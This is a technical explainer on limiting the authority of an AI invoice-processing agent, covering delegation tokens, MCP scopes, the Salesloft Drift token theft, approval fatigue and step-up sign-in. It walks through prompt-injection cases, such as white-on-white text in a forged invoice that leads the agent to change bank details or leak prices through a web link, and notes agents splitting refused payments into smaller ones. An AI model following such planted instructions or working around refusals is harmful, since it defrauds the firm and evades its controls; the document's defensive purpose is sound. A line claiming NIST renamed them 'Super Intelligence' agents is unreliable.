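A token for several services can also grant more access than it appears to, because every scope applies at every service. If the agent needs to read the mailbox, the purchase orders and the accounts, but write only to the accounts, it needs four rights. A single token with "read" and "write" for all three services grants six, including permission to alter the firm's purchase orders. Using a separate token for each service avoids granting the two extra rights.

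If the invoice agent passes work to a second agent, the next token can record the chain by nesting one "act" entry inside another. The accounting service must base its decision on the user and the current agent, and may treat the earlier agents only as a history. If a firm distrusts one of its agents, the authorisation server would have to refuse the token exchange, because the accounting service can't be expected to refuse a request just because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

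| Way of signing in | What the log shows | What a mistake can reach | Who else loses access if the firm shuts it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's session | The bookkeeper | Everything she can reach | The bookkeeper |
| A shared service account | An account name that could mean any of several programs | Everything any of those programs needs | The other programs |
| Its own identity plus a delegation | The bookkeeper and the agent | Whatever the delegation allows, which may still be too much | Nobody |

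### What the standards bodies propose

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used sign-in standard OpenID Connect, favours delegation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025). It says an agent should be able to show what a user has delegated to it while remaining distinguishable from her. It considers today's OAuth tools adequate for simple cases, such as a company's agent using the company's own systems while the user waits, but treats agents that run unattended, work across several organisations or delegate to other agents as unsolved. The invoice agent uses the firm's own accounts, but it also runs overnight and deals with a bank, so it has features of both the simple and the unsolved cases.

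NIST has not yet settled most of its proposals. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project to show how existing standards apply to agents, leading to a practice guide with worked examples. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outsiders.

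The questions they put to the public show how much is unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to bind it to a human identity when a person has to approve something. They also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre running the work, offers a summary of those comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (The page now calls the programs "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence".)

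NIST took a firmer position in its August post, which draws on those comments. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation's position is similar, and no one has made a serious case for shared credentials beyond their convenience.

Despite agreement on the principle, existing specifications don't represent a delegated agent consistently across different kinds of token (McGuinness, 2026). McGuinness's proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make every token distinguish the registered application, the person who authorised the work and the agent doing it. It is an individual's draft, so a builder can't assume that other companies' services will follow it.

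### The confused deputy

A delegation token shows that the invoice agent is acting for the bookkeeper, but it can't show that she wanted a particular action. An outsider can exploit this gap.

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example is a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it stored usage statistics there. Customers could also tell it where to save debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

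With the invoice agent, the outsider can change the firm's records without even having an account. Suppose a fraudster emails the firm an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. It includes a note, in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts system should update its record before paying. A person wouldn't see the note, but the agent reads it with the rest of the page and may treat it as part of its job. If so, it calls the accounting service to change the bank details. The service correctly finds that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and includes suppliers:write, so it makes the change.

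Better identification wouldn't have prevented this, but an investigator can at least rule out that the bookkeeper did it personally if the log names both the bookkeeper and the agent.

A smaller starting authority would have prevented the change. The token shown earlier has only two read scopes, so the accounting service would reject the change even if the invoice had completely misled the agent. Booth and colleagues distinguish between preventing such injected instructions and limiting the harm when they succeed. Restricting starting authority limits the harm, which matters because no known technique reliably stops a language model from following instructions in a document it reads.

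A fraudster could still do harm through an agent that has only read access. The hidden text could make the agent misreport the invoice to the owner, who might then approve a payment because of the false summary. If the agent later receives permission to edit suppliers for a legitimate reason, the fraudster's note may still be in the text it is working from, and the agent could then act on it.

The services themselves can cause a related problem. If the mailbox service receives a token that the accounting service also accepts, it can pass the token on and act there with the agent's authority. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the client, the part of the agent's software that makes requests, to specify which server each token is for. Servers must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass them on.

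### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The thefts from users of Drift in August 2025 show the risk of giving a valid credential broad standing authority. Drift, which belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections so that it could work without anyone signing in each time.

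According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the thief used the tokens from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data, and searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The tokens were valid, so the thief did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

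Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it, and published a timeline of the theft. At 22:14:08 on 12 August, the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential, and one second later requested a list of every type of record there. Over the following days, the thief counted the accounts, contacts and users, and studied how the support team handled cases. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of the support cases in a bulk export that took three minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help, but it detected no suspicious use of them.

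A chat tool for website visitors might reasonably need to open a support case, and perhaps to look up the visitor's earlier ones. It is hard to see why it would need to list every type of record or export all cases at once. Cloudflare afterwards advised auditing every connected application to make sure it has only the access its function requires.

The thief also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues note that these could open only the accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. The thief tried to hide the export jobs by deleting them, but this didn't affect the logs. Because Drift signed in under its own name, investigators could search those logs for the "Drift connection user". This separate identity made the theft easier to trace but didn't reduce how much was stolen.

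Narrower permissions would have reduced the losses but not eliminated them. If Drift needed to read past cases, a thief with its token could have read them too, though more slowly without bulk export. NIST recommends tying each token to a key that its holder must prove it has, so that a copied token is useless by itself. That might have helped here, unless Drift kept the keys in the same environment as the tokens.

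The Drift case involved a human thief and an ordinary integration, and the chat agent's language model seems to have played no part. It is still a useful warning for the invoice agent that read-only access can be harmful, because the thief could get everything they wanted by reading data.

### How an MCP client chooses its first scopes

Somebody has to decide which scopes go into the agent's first token. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026, that choice begins with a refusal. The agent's client contacts a server without a token, and the server answers with status code 401, meaning that it requires authorisation. The response tells the client where to find the server's metadata, a short public description that includes the address of the authorisation server. It should also include the scopes that the request needs. In the specification's example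 the refusal reads, in part:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read"
```

The client then asks the authorisation server for only files:read. The user signs in and consents, the authorisation server issues a token, and the client repeats its request.

Servers "should" include the scopes, which is weaker than "must", so some won't. A client that isn't given any scopes requests every scope listed in the metadata field scopes_supported. If that field is missing too, the client requests no particular scope, and under Hardt's OAuth framework the authorisation server either applies its own default or refuses the request. The draft edition on the official Model Context Protocol site keeps the same order.

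The fallback's safety depends entirely on which scopes the server's builder put in the list. Suppose the accounting server's list contains invoices:read, orders:read, ledger:write, suppliers:write and payments:create. A client with no hint requests all five. The bookkeeper, who wants to get started, clicks "Allow", and the agent can change bank details and pay invoices before it has read any. If the list contained only the two read scopes, the same client would get a token that doesn't allow it to change bank details or pay invoices.

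The specification describes scopes_supported as the minimal set of scopes for basic functionality, with the client requesting more later as it needs them. But a builder could easily take the name to mean a complete catalogue and list every scope, and the protocol doesn't check the list. A careful builder therefore includes a scope hint in every 401 response and keeps the list short in case a client ignores the hint.

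The hint also needs checking, because clients must treat it as authoritative for the current request even if it includes scopes that aren't on the list. A carelessly configured server can ask for too many scopes in its first refusal. A firm can set the limit most safely at its own authorisation server, which can issue fewer scopes than the client requested.

This does not apply to every MCP connection. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and a server that runs as a local program on the user's computer should take its credentials from its environment. The agent can then initially do whatever those credentials allow. If they belong to the bookkeeper, the agent again has the same access as if it were working in her session.

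### Setting the starting authority

For the invoice agent, the accounting service should allow a call only if it passes three conditions. The bookkeeper must be allowed to make the call herself, the firm's policy must allow this agent to make it, and the token must include a scope for it. In set notation,

starting authority = U ∩ P ∩ T

where U is what the user may do, P is what the policy permits the agent and T is what the token allows. The bookkeeper can change a supplier's bank details, so that action is in U, but the firm leaves it out of P. The agent can't do it even if a careless server persuades its client to request suppliers:write. The first condition works in the other direction. If the policy lets the agent read contracts but the bookkeeper may not, the agent can't read them when it is working for her.

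To decide what goes into P, the firm can start with the reads the agent needs for discovery. The firm then doesn't have to predict the whole task, which partly answers the question Booth and colleagues raise about unpredictable actions.

| What the agent has to find out | Starting permission | What the firm leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoices have arrived | Read the invoices mailbox | Other mailboxes, and sending or forwarding mail |
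| Whether the firm ordered the goods | Read open purchase orders | Payroll, contracts and any edits |
| Whether the supplier is known | Look up one supplier at a time | Exporting the supplier list, and changing bank details |

A company-wide mail:read scope would let the agent open the owner's correspondence with her lawyer, even though the agent couldn't alter anything. The agent shouldn't have bulk export, because it handles invoices one at a time and the Drift thief needed only one export job to copy Cloudflare's cases. It also shouldn't have write access to its own log.

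Opening a web link can send information out, even though it looks like reading. A malicious invoice could contain an instruction to fetch an address that has the firm's purchase prices written into it, and if the agent followed it, whoever runs the website would receive those prices. The agent's starting authority should therefore exclude web access or limit it to a few sites the firm has chosen.

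Under tight limits, the agent may have to stop and ask when a supplier sends an invoice to the wrong mailbox or keeps its terms in a contract that the agent can't read. If that happens several times a day, the firm has probably set the starting authority too low and should add the specific permission the agent keeps asking for.

### Which of the 400 calls should succeed

The test uses a copy of the firm's systems, so that a failure doesn't move real money. The reviewer signs the agent in, gives it only the starting permissions, and replays the 400 calls it made on an ordinary day. Replaying them is better than setting the agent to work, because an agent that is refused early may give up and never attempt the payments.

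| Kind of call | Calls | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of invoices, purchase orders and supplier records | 360 | All succeed |
| Internal edits, such as assigning an invoice to a budget line | 30 | All refused |
| Payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers | 8 | All refused |
| Payments that are larger or go to a new supplier | 2 | All refused |

Signing in still grants everything if all 400 calls succeed, but the agent can't find out what its work requires if some of the 360 reads fail. The services, not the agent, have to refuse calls, because a malicious invoice can change the agent's judgement.

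A score of 360 isn't enough for a pass, because the 400 calls cover only the agent's normal work, and an agent with far too much authority could get the same score. The reviewer should add some calls the agent never normally makes, such as changing a supplier's bank details, opening the payroll folder, exporting every purchase order and forwarding an email to an outside address, and confirm that they all fail. Finally, the reviewer should check that a few random log entries, including some refusals, each identify both the bookkeeper and the agent.

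## Choosing which actions need further authorisation

With only its starting authority, the invoice agent can make its 360 reads but none of its 40 edits and payments. The firm could allow some of those 40 under rules it writes once, and require fresh evidence, such as the owner's approval, for the others. It needs to check enough of them to stop wrong payments from leaving the bank, but not so many that the owner learns to approve requests without reading them.

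### What makes an action sensitive

Reversibility matters because it limits the damage a mistake can do. If the agent assigns an invoice to the wrong budget line, the bookkeeper can move it back next week, but a payment to a fraudster usually can't be recovered and an email can't be unsent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does something similar in "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked because developers can review them later through version control, which records each change.

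The value at stake is the most the firm could lose if the action is wrong. For a payment, this is the amount paid. The loss from deleting the only copy of a contract or exporting every customer's details is harder to estimate.

Whether an action needs further authorisation also depends on who receives the money or data. The agent can safely send a price list to the bookkeeper, but not to a stranger. A recipient should count as known only if the firm has put them on a list; an address in an invoice is not enough.

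Changes to permissions are worth checking even when they look small. The bank-details fraud began with an edit that takes seconds to make or undo. Giving another program access to the books or raising the agent's own payment limit can be just as damaging. Anthropic's default rules stop its agent from disabling logs or editing its own permissions.

A builder can't simply require approval for everything irreversible, because that would include all ten payments. One workable rule for the invoice agent is

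further authorisation needed = C or (I and (V > L or N))

where C means that the action changes permissions or payment details, I means that it is hard to undo, V is the possible loss, L is the firm's limit and N means that the recipient is not on the firm's list. With a limit of €1,000, assigning an invoice to a budget line passes because the bookkeeper can undo it. A €900 payment to a known supplier passes because the amount and the recipient are both acceptable. A €4,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval.

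Some actions should never prompt the owner for approval. The *Framework* first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally, and then allow rules, which pass low-risk ones. A person decides on the rest. Changes to bank details belong on the deny list because the firm's policy already leaves them to the bookkeeper.

### Why the tool's name is a poor guide

Many agents ask for permission one tool at a time. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a product inquiry. The agent requests permission to search for prices and email a brochure, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow". That permission covers any later search or email, regardless of attachment or recipient. The agent then searches the user's whole home directory and emails out a sensitive file it finds there, without another prompt, because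 the user has already approved both tools.

Tool names and descriptions don't reliably show what a tool can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label 120 tools by the kinds of action each performs, such as spending, sending or deleting. Software that looked for action words in the name or description identified the main action for 78.3 per cent of the tools, but the complete set of actions for only 43.3 per cent. A language model that also read the list of inputs did better, at 90.0 and 72.5 per cent. But in simulations of rules that each forbade one kind of action, the model let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

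Even a perfect label would describe the tool, not the individual call. The important details are in the call's arguments, which are the values the agent supplies, such as a recipient and an amount. The payment service receives these two values as separate fields, so ordinary code can compare the amount with €1,000 and the recipient with the supplier list.

Free-form commands are harder to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. If the service can't determine what a call will do, it should treat the call as sensitive.

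### What each rule costs in prompts

The firm can now count how often each rule would interrupt the owner. The table assumes 15 seconds per prompt and no other restrictions on the agent.

| What the owner approves | Prompts a day | Time a day | What goes ahead without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 400 | 100 minutes | Nothing |
| Every edit and payment | 40 | 10 minutes | All reads, including bulk exports |
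| Every payment | 10 | 2.5 minutes | All reads and edits, including changes to bank details |
| Payments that are large or go to a new supplier | 2 | 30 seconds | All reads and edits, and any number of payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers |

Fifteen seconds is half the time assumed earlier for each of the 400 approvals, and is probably a fair estimate for a quick look. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, and the median decision on a conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they had to approve everything. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a field study of 2,559 people at a Californian university, approving a login on a phone also took nearly eight seconds.

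A proper review takes longer. When Hossain and colleagues also showed people the original instructions and a log of the agent's actions, the median review time rose to 38.6 seconds. At that rate, approving 400 calls would take the owner more than four hours.

Most of the time saved comes from letting the agent read without asking for approval, which frees 90 minutes a day. This is safe only if the agent's starting authority excludes bulk exports and private folders. Letting it edit without approval is also safe only if the accounting service blocks changes to bank details.

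Cutting the prompts from ten to two lets the owner see the two unusual payments without eight routine ones around them, which matters more than the two minutes it saves.

### Why a limit per payment needs a cumulative limit

A limit of €1,000 per payment doesn't limit the total. An agent could make 50 payments of €900 to known suppliers, spending €45,000 without triggering a request for further authorisation.

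This can happen without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. If the payment service refuses to pay a known supplier €4,000, the agent may try five payments of €800.

The service should therefore also keep running totals. It could let the invoice agent make up to eight payments a day without approval, totalling at most €8,000, with no more than €1,000 going to any one supplier. In the fraud described earlier, the agent paid three invoices of €900 to a false account. The daily total would have allowed all three, but the supplier limit would have stopped the second and third, cutting the loss from €2,700 to €900. A fraudster could still take €900 every day, so the firm also needs a monthly limit for each supplier, based on the firm's normal orders. European payment rules similarly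 combine limits on single payments with cumulative limits when exempting small payments from strong authentication.

The running total has to be correct when two payments arrive together. Suppose the agent has already paid out €7,500 that day and submits two €500 payments at once. If the service checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the €8,000 daily limit, and the day's total reaches €8,500. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks session history and budgets, and note that its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time. The payment service should reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next.

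Some harm builds up over several steps but involves no quantity that a system could add up. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the request is wrong only because the file's contents came from the raw invoices.

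Their remedy is a monitor that records which sources each file came from and keeps that history when the agent copies or transforms the file. They tested it on simulated attacks against two small language models. For one model, blocking every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced the runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor received only partial records, blocking everything it couldn't assess left only 76.7 per cent of ordinary tasks complete. The method is promising, but it depends on complete records of what the agent did.

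### Approval fatigue

People who approve many similar requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Attackers were exploiting it in ordinary logins before AI agents were common. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's fact sheet *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes "push bombing", in which an attacker who already has a user's password triggers repeated login notifications on the user's phone until the user approves one by accident or to make them stop.

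Users who accept a fraudulent approval request have often received only a few. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports from Microsoft's studies that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024, in which users accepted 5 per cent of the fraudulent requests. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests. Habit or confusion seems a better explanation than fatigue, since so few requests can hardly have worn them down.

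CISA recommends number matching as an interim fix. The user has to type a number from the login screen into her phone, which she can't do if only an attacker can see that screen. Comparing two codes and tapping "approve" is much weaker. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), 65 participants did this in 24 login trials each and approved about half of the fraudulent attempts. The paper describes the danger of an attacker logging in just after the user, when she is expecting a notification. Similarly, the invoice agent's owner expects requests from the agent all day, so a wrong one doesn't stand out.

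Anthropic's post on building auto mode reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users have stopped reading them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, and this contrast suggests more strongly that they approve prompts without reading them, though a plan is also easier to disagree with than a single command.

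Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission prompt, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but about five in six testers failed to refuse the command even early in a session. However, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

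Hossain and colleagues, who have no such product to promote, also found that people miss many unsafe requests. Their participants approved 55 per cent of them when the prompt contained only a short description. Each person made 12 decisions, which is too few for fatigue to explain much of this. Adding the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log lowered the figure to 32.5 per cent, so people were failing partly because the prompt contained too little information. However, half of the requests were unsafe, and an owner who sees one unsafe request a month may well do worse.

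When prompts become too frequent, some users turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some had both problems). Because people chose what to report, these figures don't show how common the behaviour is.

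Yan's main experiment gives reason to doubt that showing people fewer prompts solves the problem. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants were asked to approve each action, and some saw only the actions a model referred to them. Others began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data.

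| How the agent got permission | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the requests they saw that went beyond the task. Not all of those approvals were mistakes, since one request was to call the airport and confirm a flight. But 17 of the 23 people asked to let the agent read their private messages agreed. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

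### How Conleash offers bounded choices

A yes-or-no prompt gives the owner two poor options. She can approve one call and see the same question again, or approve the tool and never see it again. Conleash, a research prototype that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, lets her approve a defined range of calls instead. It sits between the agent and its tools, and works as follows:

1. The user can write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates each rule into formal logic, and the software tries the result on test cases before accepting it.
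2. When the agent calls a tool, Conleash intercepts the call. A language model describes where the data comes from, where it is going, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting.
3. Conventional software compares this description with the rules. It blocks a call that breaks an absolute rule and runs a call that falls within an earlier approval. Otherwise it asks the user.
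4. The prompt offers a few boundaries of different widths. For a file search, the user might choose between the current file and its parent folder.
5. Her choice becomes a rule, and later calls inside the boundary run without a prompt.
6. After each call, any sensitivity label passes to the result. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, Conleash treats the archive as sensitive too.

In step 3, an earlier approval covers a new call only if it covers it in all four respects. If c is the call and a is the approval,

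a covers c when source(c) ⊑ source(a), destination(c) ⊑ destination(a), sensitivity(c) ⊑ sensitivity(a) and effects(c) ⊑ effects(a)

where ⊑ means "lies within". Permission to read the sales folder therefore covers reading one file in it, but not deleting that file or reading a file somewhere else.

Suppose the invoice agent wants to email a payment notice to a supplier. The owner could let the agent send this notice to this address, any file in the payment-notices folder to this address, or any file in that folder to anyone at the supplier's company. Even the widest permission wouldn't let the agent send the price list to a stranger.

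Li and colleagues tested Conleash on ConsentBench, their own collection of 984 simulated sessions containing 3,538 tool calls. It decided correctly on 98.2 per cent of calls, allowing 98.3 per cent of harmless ones and catching 99.4 per cent of those that went too far. However, errors accumulate over a session, and when the agent used tools from several servers, Conleash got every call right in 82.6 per cent of sessions.

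The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Conleash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. An "Always Allow" permission caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to label the calls. They acknowledge that auto mode is instead meant to find actions that are risky in themselves. Crossing a boundary isn't necessarily harmful, but in one session an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another.

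The 16 participants in the user study chose "Always Allow" for 46.3 per cent of decisions when it had a boundary, compared with 13.3 per cent when it covered the whole tool, and 15 of them preferred Conleash. Earlier approvals let 41.9 per cent of calls run without a prompt. This is encouraging evidence that people will make a lasting decision if they can limit it. But the study mostly measured what they granted and preferred, and a larger one would need to measure whether they refuse more harmful requests.

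The prototype also has practical limits. The comparison in step 3 takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the language model in step 2 takes 4.69 seconds, which would add about 31 minutes to the invoice agent's 400 calls unless the software reused earlier descriptions. The model can also describe a call wrongly. Conleash cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", and none of its four dimensions is an amount of money, so the payment service would still have to enforce the firm's payment limits.

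### Can people keep up with agents?

A common objection is that any system that depends on human approval will fail because agents work too fast. An owner who did nothing else could make 1,920 decisions in an eight-hour day, at 15 seconds each, but five invoice agents would make 2,000 calls.

Vendors add that prompts hold back useful work. Anthropic claims that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the teams that adopted auto mode may already have differed from the others.

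The arithmetic is sound, but it only rules out asking a person about every call. With suitable rules, software can decide 398 of the invoice agent's 400 calls, leaving two for the owner. Five such agents would then produce ten prompts a day, which would take two and a half minutes to answer. Coding agents already use a version of this by running commands in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent.

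The number of prompts also grows with the number of agents. A thousand invoice agents would produce 2,000 prompts a day, again too many for one person. A company with that many agents would need more approvers or narrower exceptions.

Rules also help only if somebody commits to them, and Yan's participants mostly didn't. That may be because the choices were so broad. A single rule for all spending forces people to choose between allowing every purchase and being prompted for each one. A firm can set a narrower rule, such as allowing payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers. Li and colleagues' results support this explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

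Michael and Roesner's review, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated prompts: a language model that reviews each action and that users can barely control. Such a reviewer does not tire, but it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, its version, auto mode, wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions, which would be one or two of the invoice agent's calls a day. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

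For the invoice agent, fixed rules should come first, because the payment service can apply them exactly. A model could then screen calls that the rules can't interpret, such as free-text emails, and the owner would decide on large and unfamiliar payments. The firm might later let a proven agent make larger payments without asking.

### Testing the rule on a day's log

The firm has to measure both how many harmful actions a rule catches and how many prompts it shows, because neither a rule that prompts for every action nor one that never prompts is useful. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) measured both for risk-based login, which requires extra proof only when a login looks unusual. When the system was set to block 99.5 per cent of "naive" attackers, the average user had to authenticate again at every second login. Blocking at least 82.76 per cent of "very targeted" attackers required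 this at every login.

For the invoice agent, the reviewer takes a copy of an ordinary day's log and adds ten harmful calls:

- two reads, which export every purchase order and open the payroll folder
- three edits, which change a supplier's bank details, delete a purchase order and give another program access to the books
- two payments, of €4,000 to a new supplier and €6,000 to a known one, both based on forged invoices
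- three duplicate payments of €900 to one known supplier

The reviewer then runs each rule over the log and counts the ordinary calls that cause a prompt, the harmful calls that the rule refuses outright, and the harmful calls that it sends to the owner. The last column shows an estimate of how many harmful calls would be stopped if the owner refused 45 per cent of those she saw, as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with conventional prompts.

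| Rule | Ordinary prompts | Refused outright | Sent to the owner | Probably stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 400 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Ask about every edit and payment | 40 | 0 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Ask about every payment | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ask about large or new-supplier payments | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus a deny list and a daily limit of €1,000 per supplier | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 |

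The combined rule does best because its deny list stops the two reads and three edits without relying on anyone's attention. The supplier limit lets the first duplicate payment through but sends the second and third to the owner. The count of two ordinary prompts depends on no supplier normally receiving more than €1,000 a day in small payments, which the firm can check in its log.

The 45 per cent comes from volunteers in an experiment, and it is surely too optimistic for the first row, since few people would read the 400th prompt as carefully as the first. To measure its own figure, the firm can occasionally send the owner a harmless test request with an obvious fault, such as an invoice for goods the firm never ordered, and record whether she refuses it. If she approves most of these requests, the firm should move more decisions into fixed rules or improve the information in the prompt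 before giving the agent more authority.

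## Asking for a fresher sign-in or a wider permission

When the firm's rule stops a payment, the accounting service has to indicate what would let the payment through. This may be the owner's approval of that exact payment, a more recent sign-in, or a permission that the agent's token lacks. Developers use "step-up" for both the sign-in and the permission, and people who build or document agents often confuse the two.

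Step-up authentication checks whether the user has proved her identity recently and strongly enough, while step-up authorisation checks whether the token carries the required permission. An agent can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a bookkeeper's agent may have a token that includes payments:create at five in the afternoon, although she last signed in at nine that morning. Or she may have signed in a minute ago, but the agent's token still has only read scopes.

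### When the sign-in is too old

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), usually called RFC 9470, gave OAuth a standard way to request a fresher or stronger sign-in. In simple systems, the authorisation server chooses how to authenticate a user from information available in advance, such as the application and the scopes. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that requires stronger proof for expensive purchases and calculates the price threshold itself. The authorisation server has no access to that calculation, so the shop needs a way to send it the result.

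For the invoice agent, the exchange works as follows:

1. The agent's client sends a payment request with its access token.
2. The accounting service finds that the sign-in behind the token is too old or too weak. It refuses with status code 401 and the error insufficient_user_authentication, and includes its requirements.
3. The client sends the bookkeeper's browser to the authorisation server with the same requirements.
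4. She signs in, and the authorisation server issues a new token that records when and how she did so.
5. The client repeats the payment request with the new token.
6. The service checks the recorded sign-in and makes the payment.

The service can state its requirements in either or both of two parameters. The first, acr_values, lists the acceptable kinds of sign-in in order of preference, using identifiers that both servers recognise. One identifier might stand for a phishing-resistant key. The second, max_age, sets the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a sign-in prompt. NIST's time limits apply to a whole session, but max_age lets a service set a stricter limit for a single request.

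Suppose the bookkeeper signs in at 09:00 and the accounting service sets max_age to 300 seconds for payments. At 16:55 the agent's token is about to expire, so the client renews it with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. At 17:00 the agent requests a payment. Part of its decoded token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
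  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read payments:create",
  "iat": 1791392100,
  "auth_time": 1791363600
}
```

The "iat" entry is the time the server issued the token, 16:55, and "auth_time" is the time the bookkeeper signed in, 09:00. Renewal leaves auth_time unchanged because nobody has signed in again. The service calculates

age of sign-in = 17:00 − 09:00 = 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 seconds

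which is 96 times the limit, so it refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300"
```

The token itself is 300 seconds old. A service that mistakenly compared max_age with iat would accept the payment and go on accepting payments all night as long as the client kept renewing its token.

The authorisation server receives the 300-second limit with the request, so it can't rely on the bookkeeper's open session and has to prompt her to sign in again. If she does so at 17:02 and the client retries ten seconds later, the sign-in is within the limit and the payment goes through.

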